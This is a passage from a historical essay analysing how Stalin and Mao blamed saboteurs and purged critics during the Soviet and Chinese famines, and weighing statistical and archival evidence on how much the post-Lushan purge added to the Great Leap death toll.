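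According to Davies and Wheatcroft (2006) in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, Stalin wrote the article to blame local officials for excesses that were his own responsibility, and to announce a softer policy and claim credit for it. He did retreat, and The Spectator's *A Letter from Moscow* (1930) reported a series of orders intended to correct the abuses and appease the peasants. Ideological self-justification therefore doesn't always prolong a failing policy. It gave Stalin an excuse for stopping, much as "the people have learned a lesson" could have done for Mao.

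But Stalin had conceded nothing about the policy itself, so he had no reason to drop it for good. Russian Life's *Dizzy with "Success"* (2015) notes that the halt was only temporary. The 1930 harvest was excellent and, according to Penner's *The Agrarian "Strike" of 1932-33* (1998), confirmed Stalin's belief in socialist farming. He declared the grain problem solved and more than doubled exports over the next two years.

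### The missing grain of 1932

Two bad harvests followed, and then a famine that killed 5.7 million people by Davies and Wheatcroft's estimate and up to 8 million by Penner's. On 11 January 1933, in *Work in the Countryside*, Stalin (1933) told the Central Committee that the 1932 harvest had been better than the previous one, yet the state had found it harder to collect its grain. He concluded that somebody was holding grain back. Mao drew the same conclusion in February 1959.

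Stalin mostly blamed rural Communists. The government had recently allowed collective farms to sell surplus grain at market prices, which gave peasants a reason to deliver less to the state. Stalin accepted this but denied that the reform was a mistake, arguing that any revolutionary measure can do harm "if it is incorrectly carried out". The main fault he admitted in the leadership was overestimating the insight of its local officials.

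Stalin also described a new kind of enemy inside the collective farms. He said that *kulaks*, the peasants whom the party classed as rich exploiters, were now quiet, almost saintly people working as storekeepers and accountants, unlike the thick-necked men with sawn-off shotguns on party posters. In his account, they claimed to support grain deliveries and only asked the farm to keep more back for livestock, insurance and bread. A manager who wanted to keep enough grain to feed his workers therefore fit the description of a saboteur.

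Stalin (1928) said that sabotage of grain collection would last as long as there were kulaks, and proposed collective farms as part of the solution. By 1933 the state had deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, according to figures in Ellman's *The Role of Leadership Perceptions and of Intent in the Soviet Famine*, and collective farms dominated the main grain regions. But collecting grain had become harder, so Stalin's prediction seems to have failed.

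In a report on 7 January, Stalin (1933) said that the stronger the Soviet state grew, the harder the remnants of the "dying classes" would resist, because they were nearing their end. He repeated the warning in *Stalin's Report to the Seventeenth Congress* (1934). By this reasoning, removing kulaks could be expected to produce more sabotage for a time, so trouble in the villages was a sign that the policy was working.

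The Central Committee responded by setting up political departments to tighten control over the countryside and by approving a purge of the party. Officials searched the villages for grain. In a letter of 4 April 1933, translated in *From the correspondence between M.A. Sholokhov and I.V. Stalin* (2020), the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov told Stalin that to collect it, officials in his district told collective farmers how much grain they had to hand over, evicted people from their houses and sold their property.

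Stalin was probably wrong that the 1932 harvest was better than that of 1931. Some Russian historians have accepted his claim, but Davies and Wheatcroft reject it. Penner cites a government commission that reported on the North Caucasus in the same month as Stalin's speech. It found that yields per hectare were significantly lower in 1932 than in 1931 for every grain except rye.

Stalin said that some collective farms flourished while neighbouring ones with the same yields and conditions decayed, and he concluded that real Communists ran the good ones. But comparing collective farms only with each other could never reveal a fault they all shared.

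According to Penner, Andrew Cairns, a Scottish-Canadian wheat expert, walked along a road between two fields in the Kuban, part of the North Caucasus, in the summer of 1932. A German-run company farmed one of them, and its wheat looked as if it would yield two tonnes a hectare. The other belonged to a Soviet state farm and was full of thistles, and it looked as if it would yield perhaps a tenth or a twentieth as much. The company's specialist managers may explain some of the gap, but neighbouring fields have the same weather. A difference that large was a reason to question how the state organised farming, not just the loyalty of the people in charge.

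### Mao after Lushan

Mao did the same in August 1959. In *On Inner-Party Struggle* he called the dispute at Lushan part of a life-and-death struggle between the capitalist class and the proletariat, which could last another twenty to fifty years. In his September *Speech At The Enlarged Session Of The Military Affairs Committee* (Mao, 1959), he said that some of the critics had never been Marxists, only bourgeois elements who had infiltrated the party. He treated their complaints about shortages of pork, soap or grain as evidence about the critics themselves, saying that they were happy whenever there was trouble and seized on shortages to say that the leaders had done badly.

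The campaign also produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. Mao reported that provincial meetings had exposed quite a few senior officials as right opportunists within weeks. Zhang Wentian, who had supported Peng, wrote to Mao on 18 August that he must break with his "reactionary self of yesterday". Mao (1959) warmly welcomed the letter and ordered more than 160 copies for colleagues. The letter is poor evidence, because Zhang had strong reasons to write it whether or not he meant it.

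In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, the province whose grain collection he had told others to copy. Bernstein puts Xinyang's toll at 1.05 million deaths from hunger and violence, or 14% of the population. The report deeply shocked Mao. He blamed lower-level officials, not their superiors, and labelled the offenders class enemies. Yet many of the local officials who tortured people to find hidden grain did so as part of the campaign against rightists that Mao had launched at Lushan.

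Mao ordered investigations that uncovered a great deal. About two thirds of the documents in Zhou Xun's collection on the famine date from 1961 and 1962. But the investigators asked what county and village officials had done, and Bernstein finds that their reports reveal nothing about the provincial secretaries who had promoted the terror. Mao could therefore learn how people had died without anyone tracing the cause to him.

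### Liu Shaoqi on a letter that was right

On 27 January 1962, Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a conference of about 7,000 officials that quite a few of the concrete points in Peng's letter were factually correct, and that a Politburo member did nothing wrong by writing to the chairman. In the same speech he defended Peng's punishment, saying the struggle against him had still been "entirely necessary and entirely correct" (translated in Schoenhals and Stone, *More Edited Records*, 1990).

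Liu reconciled these statements by saying that the party had punished Peng for conspiring, not for writing the letter. He said Peng had belonged to a secret faction with Gao Gang and Rao Shushi, two leaders purged in the mid-1950s, and that both Gao and Peng had foreign connections. He added that Peng had kept silent at four earlier conferences, then returned from a tour abroad and written his letter in a hurry because the leaders were already correcting the mistakes and he would soon lose his chance to exploit them. Mao interrupted to say that Peng had been the faction's real leader.

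If Peng was a plotter, the accuracy of his letter was no defence, since a plotter could use true complaints for his own ends. Both his earlier silence and his speaking up counted against him. Liu said that other officials, because they had not formed a faction, had a right to make the same criticisms, for example that the steel drive had lost more than it gained. Yang Xianzhen, who had worked under Liu for years, told his staff Liu meant that the same words were an attack on the party when Peng said them but not when someone else did.

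The charges now look weak. Schoenhals and Stone report that most scholars reject the idea that Peng led the Gao affair. Gao was trying to displace Liu, not Mao. Peng and another marshal, Lin Biao, later said they had tacitly supported Gao only because he convinced them that Mao was behind him. Lin later replaced Peng as defence minister, so supporting Gao evidently did not disqualify a man Mao trusted. Schoenhals and Stone consider the evidence insufficient to evaluate the charge of foreign links, but they quote MacFarquhar's judgement that Peng was "almost certainly blameless".

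Liu may have believed the worst of anyone connected with Gao, who had wanted Liu's job. He also had practical reasons to keep condemning Peng as a conspirator. Doing so let him secure the support he needed from Mao for the retreat from the Leap and bring back officials who had shared Peng's doubts.

By 1962, however, the opinions for which the plenum had condemned Peng had turned out to be largely right, and Liu based the case against him on the conspiracy instead. When leaders keep a verdict after changing their reasons for it, those reasons probably did not produce it.

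The editors of Liu's official *Selected Works* left the passage out, though they acknowledge making cuts to the speech. Schoenhals and Stone think they most likely did so because the party had since cleared Peng, so Liu's attack contradicted the official judgement. The passage survives in a pamphlet that Red Guards published against Liu in 1967. Their hostility to Liu is a reason for caution, but someone inventing a speech to discredit him at that time would more likely have made him sympathetic to Peng.

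### Why subordinates might believe it too

Fear is the obvious reason why officials who could see the damage went along with such explanations. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), offers another reason, which is that people come to believe the explanations. In his model, members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it, so nobody is copying a better-informed neighbour. Members who put bad news out of mind waste effort they could have saved by accepting it, but they feel more hopeful while they wait for the outcome. The temptation to do this depends on how bad the truth would be, which depends partly on what other members do.

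Here is a simplified example. An official learns that a campaign is failing. If it were working, his future would be worth 10. Since it is failing, his future is worth 0 if the leader stops and −30 if the leader presses on. By not dwelling on the news, he can persuade himself that there is still a 50% chance that the campaign is working. Suppose his feelings while he waits count half as much as the final outcome. If the leader faces the facts, denial makes the wait better by

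0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 2.5

If the leader is in denial, it makes the wait better by

0.5 × 0.5 × (10 + 30) = 10

If acting on false hope wastes effort worth 5 to the official, he will deny the failure only when the leader does, because the leader's mistake will hurt him and give him more reason not to think about it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect reverses when other people's optimism is useful, as it often is in a sports team, because a member whose team-mates keep trying finds it easier to be realistic.

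Among equals, the model allows both realism and denial to sustain themselves, provided that members care enough about hope, but not too much, and that

(1 − *q*) × (*H* − *L*) < *k* × (−*L*)

Here *q* is the initial chance of good news, *H* and *L* are the project's expected value after good and bad news, and *k* is the share of each member's outcome that depends on the others. If *q* is 90%, *H* is 10 and *L* is −30, the left side is 4. The right side is 24 if *k* is 0.8, so the condition holds, but 3 if *k* is 0.1, so it fails. Collective denial is therefore most likely in groups whose members share a common fate and cannot easily leave, a description that fits a ruling communist party fairly well.

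In a hierarchy, influence runs mainly downwards, because a leader's mistakes hurt subordinates more than theirs hurt him. Bénabou concludes that a dictator need not constantly censor or coerce people to carry out crazy policies, because people have their own reasons to decide that things are not so bad. The model also explains hostility to critics. Once people have committed themselves, someone who revives the bad news only spoils their hopes, so they may refuse to listen or try to silence him. Bénabou therefore favours protecting dissent before anyone has bad news to avoid.

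People sometimes deceive themselves at their own expense. Bénabou cites a study of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the market, which suggests they did not privately expect a crash.

It is harder to tell whether this happened in China. The former secretary of a Sichuan commune where 14.5% of members had died reportedly said that a few deaths were nothing and that socialism made them inevitable. He may have found this belief easier to live with than the truth. But Bernstein also describes local authorities who intercepted villagers' letters to Mao, and an official who stops a letter about starvation probably suspects that it is true. Fear explains the interception better than Bénabou's model does. The model also does little to explain why the leader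 himself is in denial, beyond how much he values hope and how much his own mistakes would hurt him.

### Belief, cover or self-justification

A ruler who blames saboteurs for a policy's failure may believe they caused it after weighing the evidence fairly, may be lying to protect himself, or may have talked himself into believing it. The evidence should look different in each case.

| Evidence | Sincere belief | Cynical cover | Ideological self-justification |
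|---|---|---|---|
| Private papers | Blame the same people as in public | Give an accurate account of the failure | Defend the policy as he does in public |
| Treatment of results | Judges good and bad results by the same standard | Publishes whatever helps him | Accepts good results and explains away bad ones |
| When his explanation collapses | He doubts the policy | He finds a more believable story | He finds another reason why the policy was right |
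| Secret decisions | Follow from his stated explanation | Follow from the facts he denies | Reduce the damage without questioning the policy |

Stalin's conduct in 1933 fits more than one category. He plainly lied about whether there was a famine. In February he complained to two close colleagues that American correspondents had "concocted vileness" about the Kuban, and told them to stop such journalists travelling around the country (*Stalin's note to L.M. Kaganovich and V.M. Molotov* (2020)). Yet between February and July the Politburo made at least 35 top-secret decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. So even a private note from Stalin to his inner circle is not a reliable guide to what he believed.

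It is less certain whether Stalin believed his own account of the cause. Davies and Wheatcroft think he certainly blamed the peasants for the famine, and note that his closest associates blamed peasants and local officials even in their most secret letters to him. This is decent evidence that he was not purely cynical, although anyone writing to Stalin had every reason to agree with him. The belief also had some basis, since Penner describes determined resistance in the villages. But Stalin told the Central Committee in January that the peasants were not to blame at all, and a few months later wrote to Sholokhov that they had been waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. He defended the policy both times, and unless he changed his mind in between, at least one of the statements was insincere.

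In that letter, Stalin accused the peasants of using starvation as a weapon, and Ellman suggests he may have been accusing them of what he was doing himself. Ellman adds that people who commit atrocities often believe such accusations. In his later article *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, Ellman argues that Stalin pursued a policy of state terror on several fronts. Davies and Wheatcroft reply that they have found no evidence, direct or indirect, that Stalin set out to starve the peasants. They also note that the government cut its grain collection plan for 1932 from 23.5 to 19.6 million tons. On present evidence, Stalin probably lied about the famine but more or less believed what he said about its cause.

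Mao's shock at the news from Xinyang suggests that he was not just covering up something he already knew. But his explanation, that class enemies were to blame, is harder to accept as an honest mistake. He had earlier attributed such deaths to officials' fear of being called rightists. That explanation fitted Xinyang better, but by October 1960 it would have implicated the campaign he had begun at Lushan. A private note from that month showing that he had considered his earlier explanation and rejected it would be strong evidence of self-justification. If he still accepted it in private, his talk of class enemies would look like a cover-up.

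## Measuring what a purge of critics does

In late 1958 Mao blamed deaths in the countryside partly on officials' fear of being called rightists. If he was right, the campaign he launched at Lushan should have caused more deaths by increasing that fear. The number is hard to estimate because the famine began before the campaign, and the harvest shrank at about the same time as the fear grew.

### From Lushan to the villages

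The campaign soon spread far beyond Peng and his three supporters. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* reports that Mao pressed it relentlessly into the spring of 1960, along with radical policies he himself had condemned. Bernstein, citing MacFarquhar, writes that the party labelled 3.65 million cadres (officials of every rank) as rightists in 1959–60. In May 1961 it emerged that 70% of these labels, about 2.6 million, were wrong. Bernstein infers that many officials must have refused to take part in the violence or otherwise opposed it. That is probably true of some, but a county secretary who needed to show results could also have accused people who had done nothing.

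Frightened officials did much of their damage through grain quotas. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that official reports overstated the national grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959. The state expected officials to collect 80% to 90% of the surplus.

Suppose a commune harvests 100 tonnes and needs 75 for food, seed and animals. If it reports honestly and the state takes 85% of the surplus, it gives up about 21 tonnes and keeps 79. If it reports 159 tonnes, exaggerating by the same proportion as the national figure for 1959, its reported surplus is 84 tonnes and its quota is 71. It keeps 29 tonnes, well under half of what it needs. In April 1959 Mao had told officials to ignore impractical targets, but after Lushan an official who corrected his figures sounded as if he were repeating Peng's criticism.

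Collectors fell short of quotas like this one because the grain did not exist. Even so, Bernstein reports that in 1959–60 gross procurement reached 39.7% of the crop and net procurement a record 28%. In March 1959 Mao had spoken of a limit of a third. If he meant net procurement, the state stayed within that limit, and the famine still got worse.

Officials who had reported grain that did not exist then had to find it. In Shizhu County, Sichuan, county leaders had party secretaries, brigade leaders and accountants beaten and tortured to make them find hidden grain, and these men went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any cadre who did not join in the beatings was a rightist. Between 20% and 50% of the people in the commune died. In Liling County, Hunan, the violence also started at county conferences, from October 1959. A report on 11 of its communes recorded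 235 people denounced at a party conference and 120 beaten, three of whom died.

Local officials also stopped the news from getting out. In Zhou Xun's documents, Bernstein found six cases of officials intercepting letters to Mao or to party committees. A county secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to hold back 100 letters. One of them, written to Mao by a propaganda department official, described false harvest reports and mass starvation. The official's superiors sent him to hard labour. In Sichuan, a villager begged the "higher authorities" to save his brigade, whose party secretary had confiscated all the rations. The secretary identified the writer and had him savagely beaten. By April 1960, 128 people in that brigade had died of hunger. In Shizhu, some people walked to other counties to post their letters.

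Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue that the inflated yields kept the central government from recognising how widespread the famine was, or organising systematic relief, until two years after it began. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, adds that China had no all-knowing secret police of the Soviet kind and relied on regional officials whom it monitored poorly. But Mao had seen the table of 25 million people without food in April 1959, and he could have asked for an update. Bernstein says Mao essentially forgot about the subject from late summer.

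Most of these practices began before the Lushan campaign. Officials had ransacked houses for hidden grain in early 1959. Even the summary of food shortages that reached party leaders in April 1958 mentioned fear of the rightist label. It reported that in one Gansu county 2,031 people had suffered since the previous December from oedema, a swelling that starvation can cause, and that 795 had died. Bernstein blames that winter's grain collection, which officials had carried out during an earlier campaign against rightists. Lushan therefore made an existing danger worse, and any estimate of the purge's effect has to exclude the deaths that would have happened without it.

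### How many people died

The national death rate rose from 10.8 per 1,000 people in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. The average conceals enormous differences between provinces.

| Place | Deaths per 1,000 people in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Anhui | 68.6 |
| Sichuan | 54 |
| Guizhou | 52.3 |
| China as a whole | 25.4 |
| Shaanxi | 12.3 |

Some counties had far higher death rates than their provinces. In Wuwei county, Anhui, about 245,000 people, a quarter of the population, died between 1958 and 1960, according to *Grain, Local Politics, and the Making of Mao's Famine in Wuwei, 1958–1961* (Cao and Yang, 2015). Shaanxi's death rate was hardly above normal, although its officials also served under Mao and heard the same verdict on Peng. A national purge can't explain these differences unless it affected some places much more than others.

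Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million (Meng, Qian and Yared, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, 2015). Serious demographic work became possible only after Mao's death, when the State Statistical Bureau released figures it had suppressed. Several groups of demographers used those figures to estimate 27 to 30 million deaths, according to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014). Ó Gráda gives the range among specialist demographers as 18 to 32.5 million.

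Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died in normal years. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate from 10 to 15 per 1,000 lowers the estimate of famine deaths by more than 3 million a year, or about 10 million over three years. Famine also reduces births, and in a poor country some of the babies who were never born would have died in infancy, so demographers have to decide how many of those deaths to count as normal.

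Dikötter reached his figure of 45 million by adding about 12 million to the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 32.5 million, because party archives recorded more deaths than the published local histories, as Bianco (2011) explains in *Frank Dikötter, Mao’s Great Famine*. Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter's assumed normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 is implausibly low for a country where the rate had probably been about 25 just after the revolution. Dikötter also argues that officials had nothing to gain by exaggerating deaths, but Bramall, in *Agency and Famine in China’s Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, replies that a county with more deaths could plead for a smaller grain quota. The lowest estimates are doubtful too, because a 1982 survey revealed widespread under-reporting of infant deaths. About 30 million is a reasonable working figure.

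### How many died after Lushan

Dikötter makes the best-known judgement of the conference's stakes in a passage that Bianco quotes. He writes that if the leaders had reversed course there, the victims would have numbered in the millions, but tens of millions died.

The timing of the deaths gives this some support. In He and Wu's data, the average county death rate was 18 per 1,000 in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961, compared with 10 to 13 in the years around the famine. Taking 12 as normal, the excess was 6, 16 and 4, so 77% of it fell in 1960 and 1961. Any normal rate from 10 to 13 gives about the same share. If the famine killed 30 million people over these years, roughly 23 million of them died in 1960 and 1961, in addition to those who died in the last months of 1959.

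That share is too high for some places. In the countryside of Sichuan, the province with the most deaths, the death rate had already more than doubled in 1958, from 12 to 26 per 1,000, and it reached 49 in 1959. By the same calculation, only about 54% of the excess deaths in Bramall's figures for 1958 to 1961 fell in 1960 and 1961.

Changing course in August 1959 could not have prevented all the later deaths, because farmers had already planted most of that year's crop, on a smaller area than before. He and Wu cite an estimate by Kasahara and Li that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27% lower under the government's 1957 procurement policy. If 16/26 of a toll of 30 million, or about 18 million excess deaths, occurred in 1960, the 1957 policy would have prevented about 5 million of them.

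A real reversal could have done more, since the government could also have cut exports, opened its granaries and sent labourers home to farm. The grain it exported in 1959 would have fed about 19 million people for a year on a meagre ration of 17.5 kilograms a month, although some of it had left the country before the conference met. Saving Dikötter's "tens of millions" would therefore have required a quick and thorough reversal. A return to the half-hearted corrections of the spring would have saved fewer people, because those corrections had never covered grain collection.

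### An earlier purge, measured county by county

He and Wu have studied the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the purge that came before Lushan. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of the Lushan purge itself statistically. Shortly before June 1957, Mao invited open criticism of the party under a policy known as the "hundred flowers". The criticism far exceeded what he expected, and the party responded with the Anti-Rightist Campaign. By its end in 1958, the campaign had branded nearly half a million people as rightists, and many of them lost their jobs and went to labour camps. In 83 counties with suitable records, government officials made up 60% of the victims on average.

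This campaign took place before the Leap and two years before the purge of Peng at Lushan. The results from He and Wu therefore bear on the mechanism, which is whether officials who have seen colleagues punished go on to take too much grain, but they do not measure the effects of the Lushan purge.

He and Wu collected the number of victims in 1,389 counties from official local histories, which averaged 180 per county. For each year from 1954 to 1961, they also gathered death rates and calculated how much grain per person each county kept after procurement. They counted a county as over-extracted if it kept less than 165 kilograms per person, the official minimum ration for city adults who did little physical work.

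The main analysis follows the same counties over time to see whether the more heavily purged ones did worse once the Leap began. It adjusts for differences in population, rainfall, farm productivity, clan strength, party membership and the background of provincial leaders, among other things. A county with 226 victims, at the 75th percentile, was 11 percentage points more likely to suffer over-extraction than one with 55, at the 25th. The same difference in victims was associated with a famine death rate of 28 per 1,000 rather than 26, or about 8% higher. Before 1957, the more and less heavily purged counties had followed similar trends.

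A loyal county secretary might have purged more people in 1957 and seized more grain in 1959 without either causing the other. He and Wu therefore repeated the analysis for counties that changed secretary after the purge, and the effect remained. They also tested two campaigns from the early 1950s, one against counter-revolutionaries and one against corruption, and neither predicted famine deaths. This suggests that the purge's apparent effect does not just reflect places where the party was always more brutal. Missing records are a bigger worry because about a third of the counties have no figure for victims, though He and Wu found no sign that these counties had unusual death rates.

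He and Wu then used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares places just on either side of a boundary whose exact position is more or less accidental. During the civil war of 1946–49, the Communists held the north and the Nationalists held the south, and the front moved back and forth with the fighting. Counties that the Communists took later had more victims in 1957. The two researchers compared counties close to the old front line in seven provinces, using 129 to 207 counties depending on the calculation.

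The coefficients, given here in parentheses, are in logarithms. Counties just south of the line had nearly twice as many victims (0.67), and their death rate in 1960 was about 22% higher (0.20). If the purge was the only reason for the higher death rate, doubling the number of victims raised the death rate by about 38% (0.47), and going from 55 victims to 226 would nearly double it.

That effect is far larger than the 8% in the main analysis, but it is very uncertain. With a standard error of 0.18, the data are compatible with any increase from about 18% to more than threefold. The estimate also covers only 1960, the worst year, and only counties near the line.

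The old front line may also have mattered for reasons unrelated to the purge. Counties south of it probably had more officials who had served the Nationalists, and these officials had reason to be nervous under any campaign. He and Wu have a good answer to part of this objection. The southern counties kept more grain than their northern neighbours before the purge and less soon afterwards, so something must have changed in about 1957 or 1958. The purge is a strong candidate, but the Leap began then too, and it may have made officials with suspect pasts feel they had more to prove.

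The direct evidence that fear made officials exaggerate is weaker. He and Wu found 1,888 reports of extraordinary yields in the *People's Daily*, from 865 counties. Counties with more victims were more likely to appear in these reports, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. The result for victims per head is a little stronger. They found no sign that the purge increased turnover among county secretaries, which makes it less likely that fanatics had replaced moderates.

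The purge after Lushan may have had larger or smaller effects than these. The party labelled about seven times as many people in 1959–60 as in 1957–58, and the later campaign took place while people were already starving. But officials who had lived through 1957 may already have been so frightened that a second purge added little. Comparisons between counties also miss any fear that all counties shared equally, such as fear officials may have felt on learning that the defence minister had lost his post for criticising the Leap.

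### The study about careers

Some officials may have seized grain to win promotion as well as to avoid punishment. In 2011 James Kung and Shuo Chen reported that provinces took more grain if their leaders were alternate members of the Central Committee, who had no vote but could hope to become full members. They estimated that political rank explained about 17% of the excess death rate. Meng and colleagues cited the result as a complement to their own.

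The *American Political Science Review*, which published Kung and Chen's article, has since warned readers not to rely on it. According to the journal's *Expression of Concern* (2023), the article may describe some of its statistical models inaccurately and contain wrongly compiled or calculated figures, which make the core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen told the journal that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can check them.

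The notice refers readers to two articles from 2014 that discuss the errors. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) still finds that rank mattered. Among leaders ranked close to the dividing line between full and alternate members, it found a difference in procurement three times as large as the average difference between the two groups. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so few leaders can have been near the line. In the other article, Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao questioned the argument about careers and also considered political loyalty. Ambition may well have made some provincial secretaries more ruthless, but the 17% should not be used in any estimate of the famine's causes.

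### Explanations that do not need a purge

Bramall argues that historians have paid too much attention to Mao and too little to local officials. He compares neighbouring counties on the fertile plain around Chengdu, in Sichuan, with similar land, weather and access to the railway. In 1960 the death rate in Pi County reached 175 per 1,000, while in nearby Shuangliu it never went above 37. Mao's visit to Pi in March 1958 probably doesn't explain the zeal of its officials, because he visited neighbouring Guan five days later and the death rate there peaked at 50. Officials in Pi nearly tripled grain procurement between 1956 and 1959, to over half the harvest, while those in Guan raised it by about a third between 1957 and 1959.

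Bramall reasons that if provincial and central leaders had decided who starved, deaths should have been concentrated where there was the most grain to take and where it was easiest to move. Across 84 counties, he found this pattern only when he included five on the edge of the Himalayas that hardly took part in the Leap. He concludes that the differences between counties were essentially random and that the attitudes of local officials best explain them.

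Bramall's comparisons are good evidence that officials had some choice, even during the campaign. But he infers their attitudes largely from the deaths that geography and weather don't explain, and a purge could have shaped those attitudes. An official in a county where many colleagues were purged in 1957 had more reason to be zealous. Bramall is also explaining only the differences between counties. He accepts that the party's leaders caused the general disaster, since death rates rose almost everywhere in central and eastern Sichuan.

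His food figures are harder to reconcile with blaming the purge. Between 1957 and 1959, the grain available to each person in rural Sichuan fell from about 197 kilograms to 133. The smaller harvest accounts for 42 of the 64 kilograms lost, and higher procurement for most of the rest. Even at the old procurement rate, people would have had only 155 kilograms, when they needed about 200. Drought accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in output in 1959. Bad policy caused most of the damage, but officials had made many of the worst decisions, such as planting less grain and sending farmers away to make steel, before the Lushan meeting.

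Meng and colleagues put more weight on the procurement system. They calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to avoid high mortality, so people must have starved because the food was in the wrong places. The state set each region's quota in advance, based on its expected harvest, and took a larger share from productive regions. It could not easily lower the quota after a bad harvest.

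A simplified example shows why this was dangerous. Two counties each need 100 units of grain, and the state plans to take whatever they grow beyond that. Then both harvests fall 15% below expectations.

| | Productive county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 |
| Left after procurement | 70 | 82 |

The county that grew far more food ends up hungrier, and the state holds 120 units when 48 would have fed everyone. Meng and colleagues did find that provinces producing more grain per head had higher death rates during the famine, but not in other years. They estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the rigid quotas explain 32% to 43% of the deaths.

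Other evidence fits this less well. Bramall found no reliable link between productivity and deaths within Sichuan. Ó Gráda stresses that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell most. He reports that regional income and the harvest alone explain about half the variation in excess mortality. A province can grow plenty of grain and still be poor, so Ó Gráda and Meng et al. may both be right. Poverty also helps explain why the Leap was so deadly, since a richer country could have survived the same mistakes with far fewer deaths.

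A rigid quota can kill people even when officials are not afraid, but fear can make it more rigid, because the state can lower the quota only after someone reports a bad harvest. Meng and colleagues list political tensions and a weak state among the reasons the government responded so slowly. The 32% to 43% of deaths they attribute to the quotas therefore overlap with those a purge might have caused, so it would be wrong to subtract them from the total and attribute the rest to the purge.

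### How much of the toll belongs to the purge

The purge cannot have caused the deaths that came before it, or most of the fall in the 1959 harvest. It could have increased the death toll by making officials collect too much grain that autumn, by keeping the facts from Beijing, and by prolonging policies that damaged the 1960 harvest. The evidence is strongest for the excessive collection, because procurement reached a record just after Lushan and investigators' reports link the violence directly to the campaign.

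The estimate that returning to the 1957 procurement policy would have saved about 5 million lives is a useful guide to the scale of that damage, but it doesn't measure the purge's effect. Procurement had already risen in 1958–59, and inflated harvest figures would have kept it high even if Peng had stayed silent. But the estimate also excludes anyone whom earlier relief or a better harvest in 1960 would have saved. It is reasonable to attribute several million deaths to the purge and the campaign that followed it, though the evidence doesn't support a precise number.

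Attributing 20 million or more deaths to the purge also requires assuming that Mao would otherwise have ended the Leap that autumn. He might have kept cutting targets, but his corrections in the spring suggest that he would not have come close to abandoning the campaign.

Researchers could narrow the range by counting the officials labelled in each county in 1959–60 and comparing monthly procurement and deaths before and after the labelling. They would have to allow for the possibility that a county labelled more officials because it had failed to deliver its grain. In such a county, a high count might mean that local officials had tried to leave people enough to eat.

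## Finding what makes rulers reverse

Mao began to give up the Great Leap Forward in November 1960, fifteen months after purging Peng for criticising it. Xi Jinping ended China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, let his central bank raise interest rates in June 2023 after years of insisting on low ones. Each man was still in power and had championed the policy he dropped, but none conceded that the policy itself had been wrong.

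### Why the Leap stopped

In June 1960 the party's leaders warned the provinces that Beijing had about seven days' grain in stock and Tianjin about ten. They first pressed the provinces to ship grain faster. Then the harvest fell for the second year running, and in October Mao read the report on mass deaths in Xinyang. On 3 November the Central Committee issued an emergency directive that gave units below the communes more control of farming and let peasants keep private plots and trade at local markets.

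In 1961 the government let villages close their canteens, began moving about 20 million people from towns back to the countryside, and imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain. By official figures, net procurement fell from 28% of the harvest in 1959 to about 17% in 1961, close to its level before the Leap.

Mao had known since the spring of 1959 that millions of people had no food, so news of hunger was not enough to stop him. By late 1960 there was much less grain left to take, and the cities were in danger too. The Xinyang report clearly shocked him, but it arrived within weeks of the bad harvest, so it is hard to say whether the report or the harvest influenced him more.

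### The conference of 1962

More than 7,000 officials met in Beijing in January and February 1962 to review what had gone wrong. Liu Shaoqi attributed 30% of the trouble to natural disasters and 70% to human error, a ratio he said he had heard from peasants in Hunan. Mao gave his own account on 30 January in *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee* (1962). He said that other leaders shared the blame for the centre's mistakes, but "the person primarily responsible should be me". He had criticised himself at a meeting the previous June and was annoyed that many districts had not heard about it. He admitted that he knew little about industry and commerce. In 1957 he had talked of overtaking Britain's steel output in fifteen years, but he now expected China to need more than a century to build a strong socialist economy.

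But Mao also endorsed Liu's judgement that the party's line had been correct for the past four years and that the mistakes were in carrying it out. He recalled that the Red Army had shrunk from 300,000 men to under 30,000 in the 1930s, and said it was stronger afterwards because it had learned from its defeats. He had used the same kind of argument at Lushan to defend the Leap, and now it let him end the Leap without disowning it.

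Mao was harsher about provincial secretaries. He described a lively meeting that fell silent when the provincial secretary walked in, and warned that leaders who stop people from speaking will base their decisions on one-sided and incorrect material. His warning fits what happened after Lushan, though he was talking about other people. He added that under correct leadership, anyone wrongly punished could soon be cleared and receive an apology. Three days earlier, Liu had told the same conference that Peng's punishment was right.

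Mao called the conference himself and nobody pushed him aside at it, though many historians have treated it as a defeat for him. One reason they do is that Peng Zhen, the mayor of Beijing and no relation of Peng Dehuai, told its drafting committee that even the chairman had made mistakes. Torigian, reviewing Yen-Lin Chung's biography of the mayor, explains that Mao had wanted this. Deng Xiaoping and Peng Zhen had first drafted a statement taking all the blame themselves, and Mao complained that they were treating him like a saint. Pressure from colleagues therefore doesn't explain the retreat very well, since Mao could tolerate some criticism when he had asked for it and could decide how far it went.

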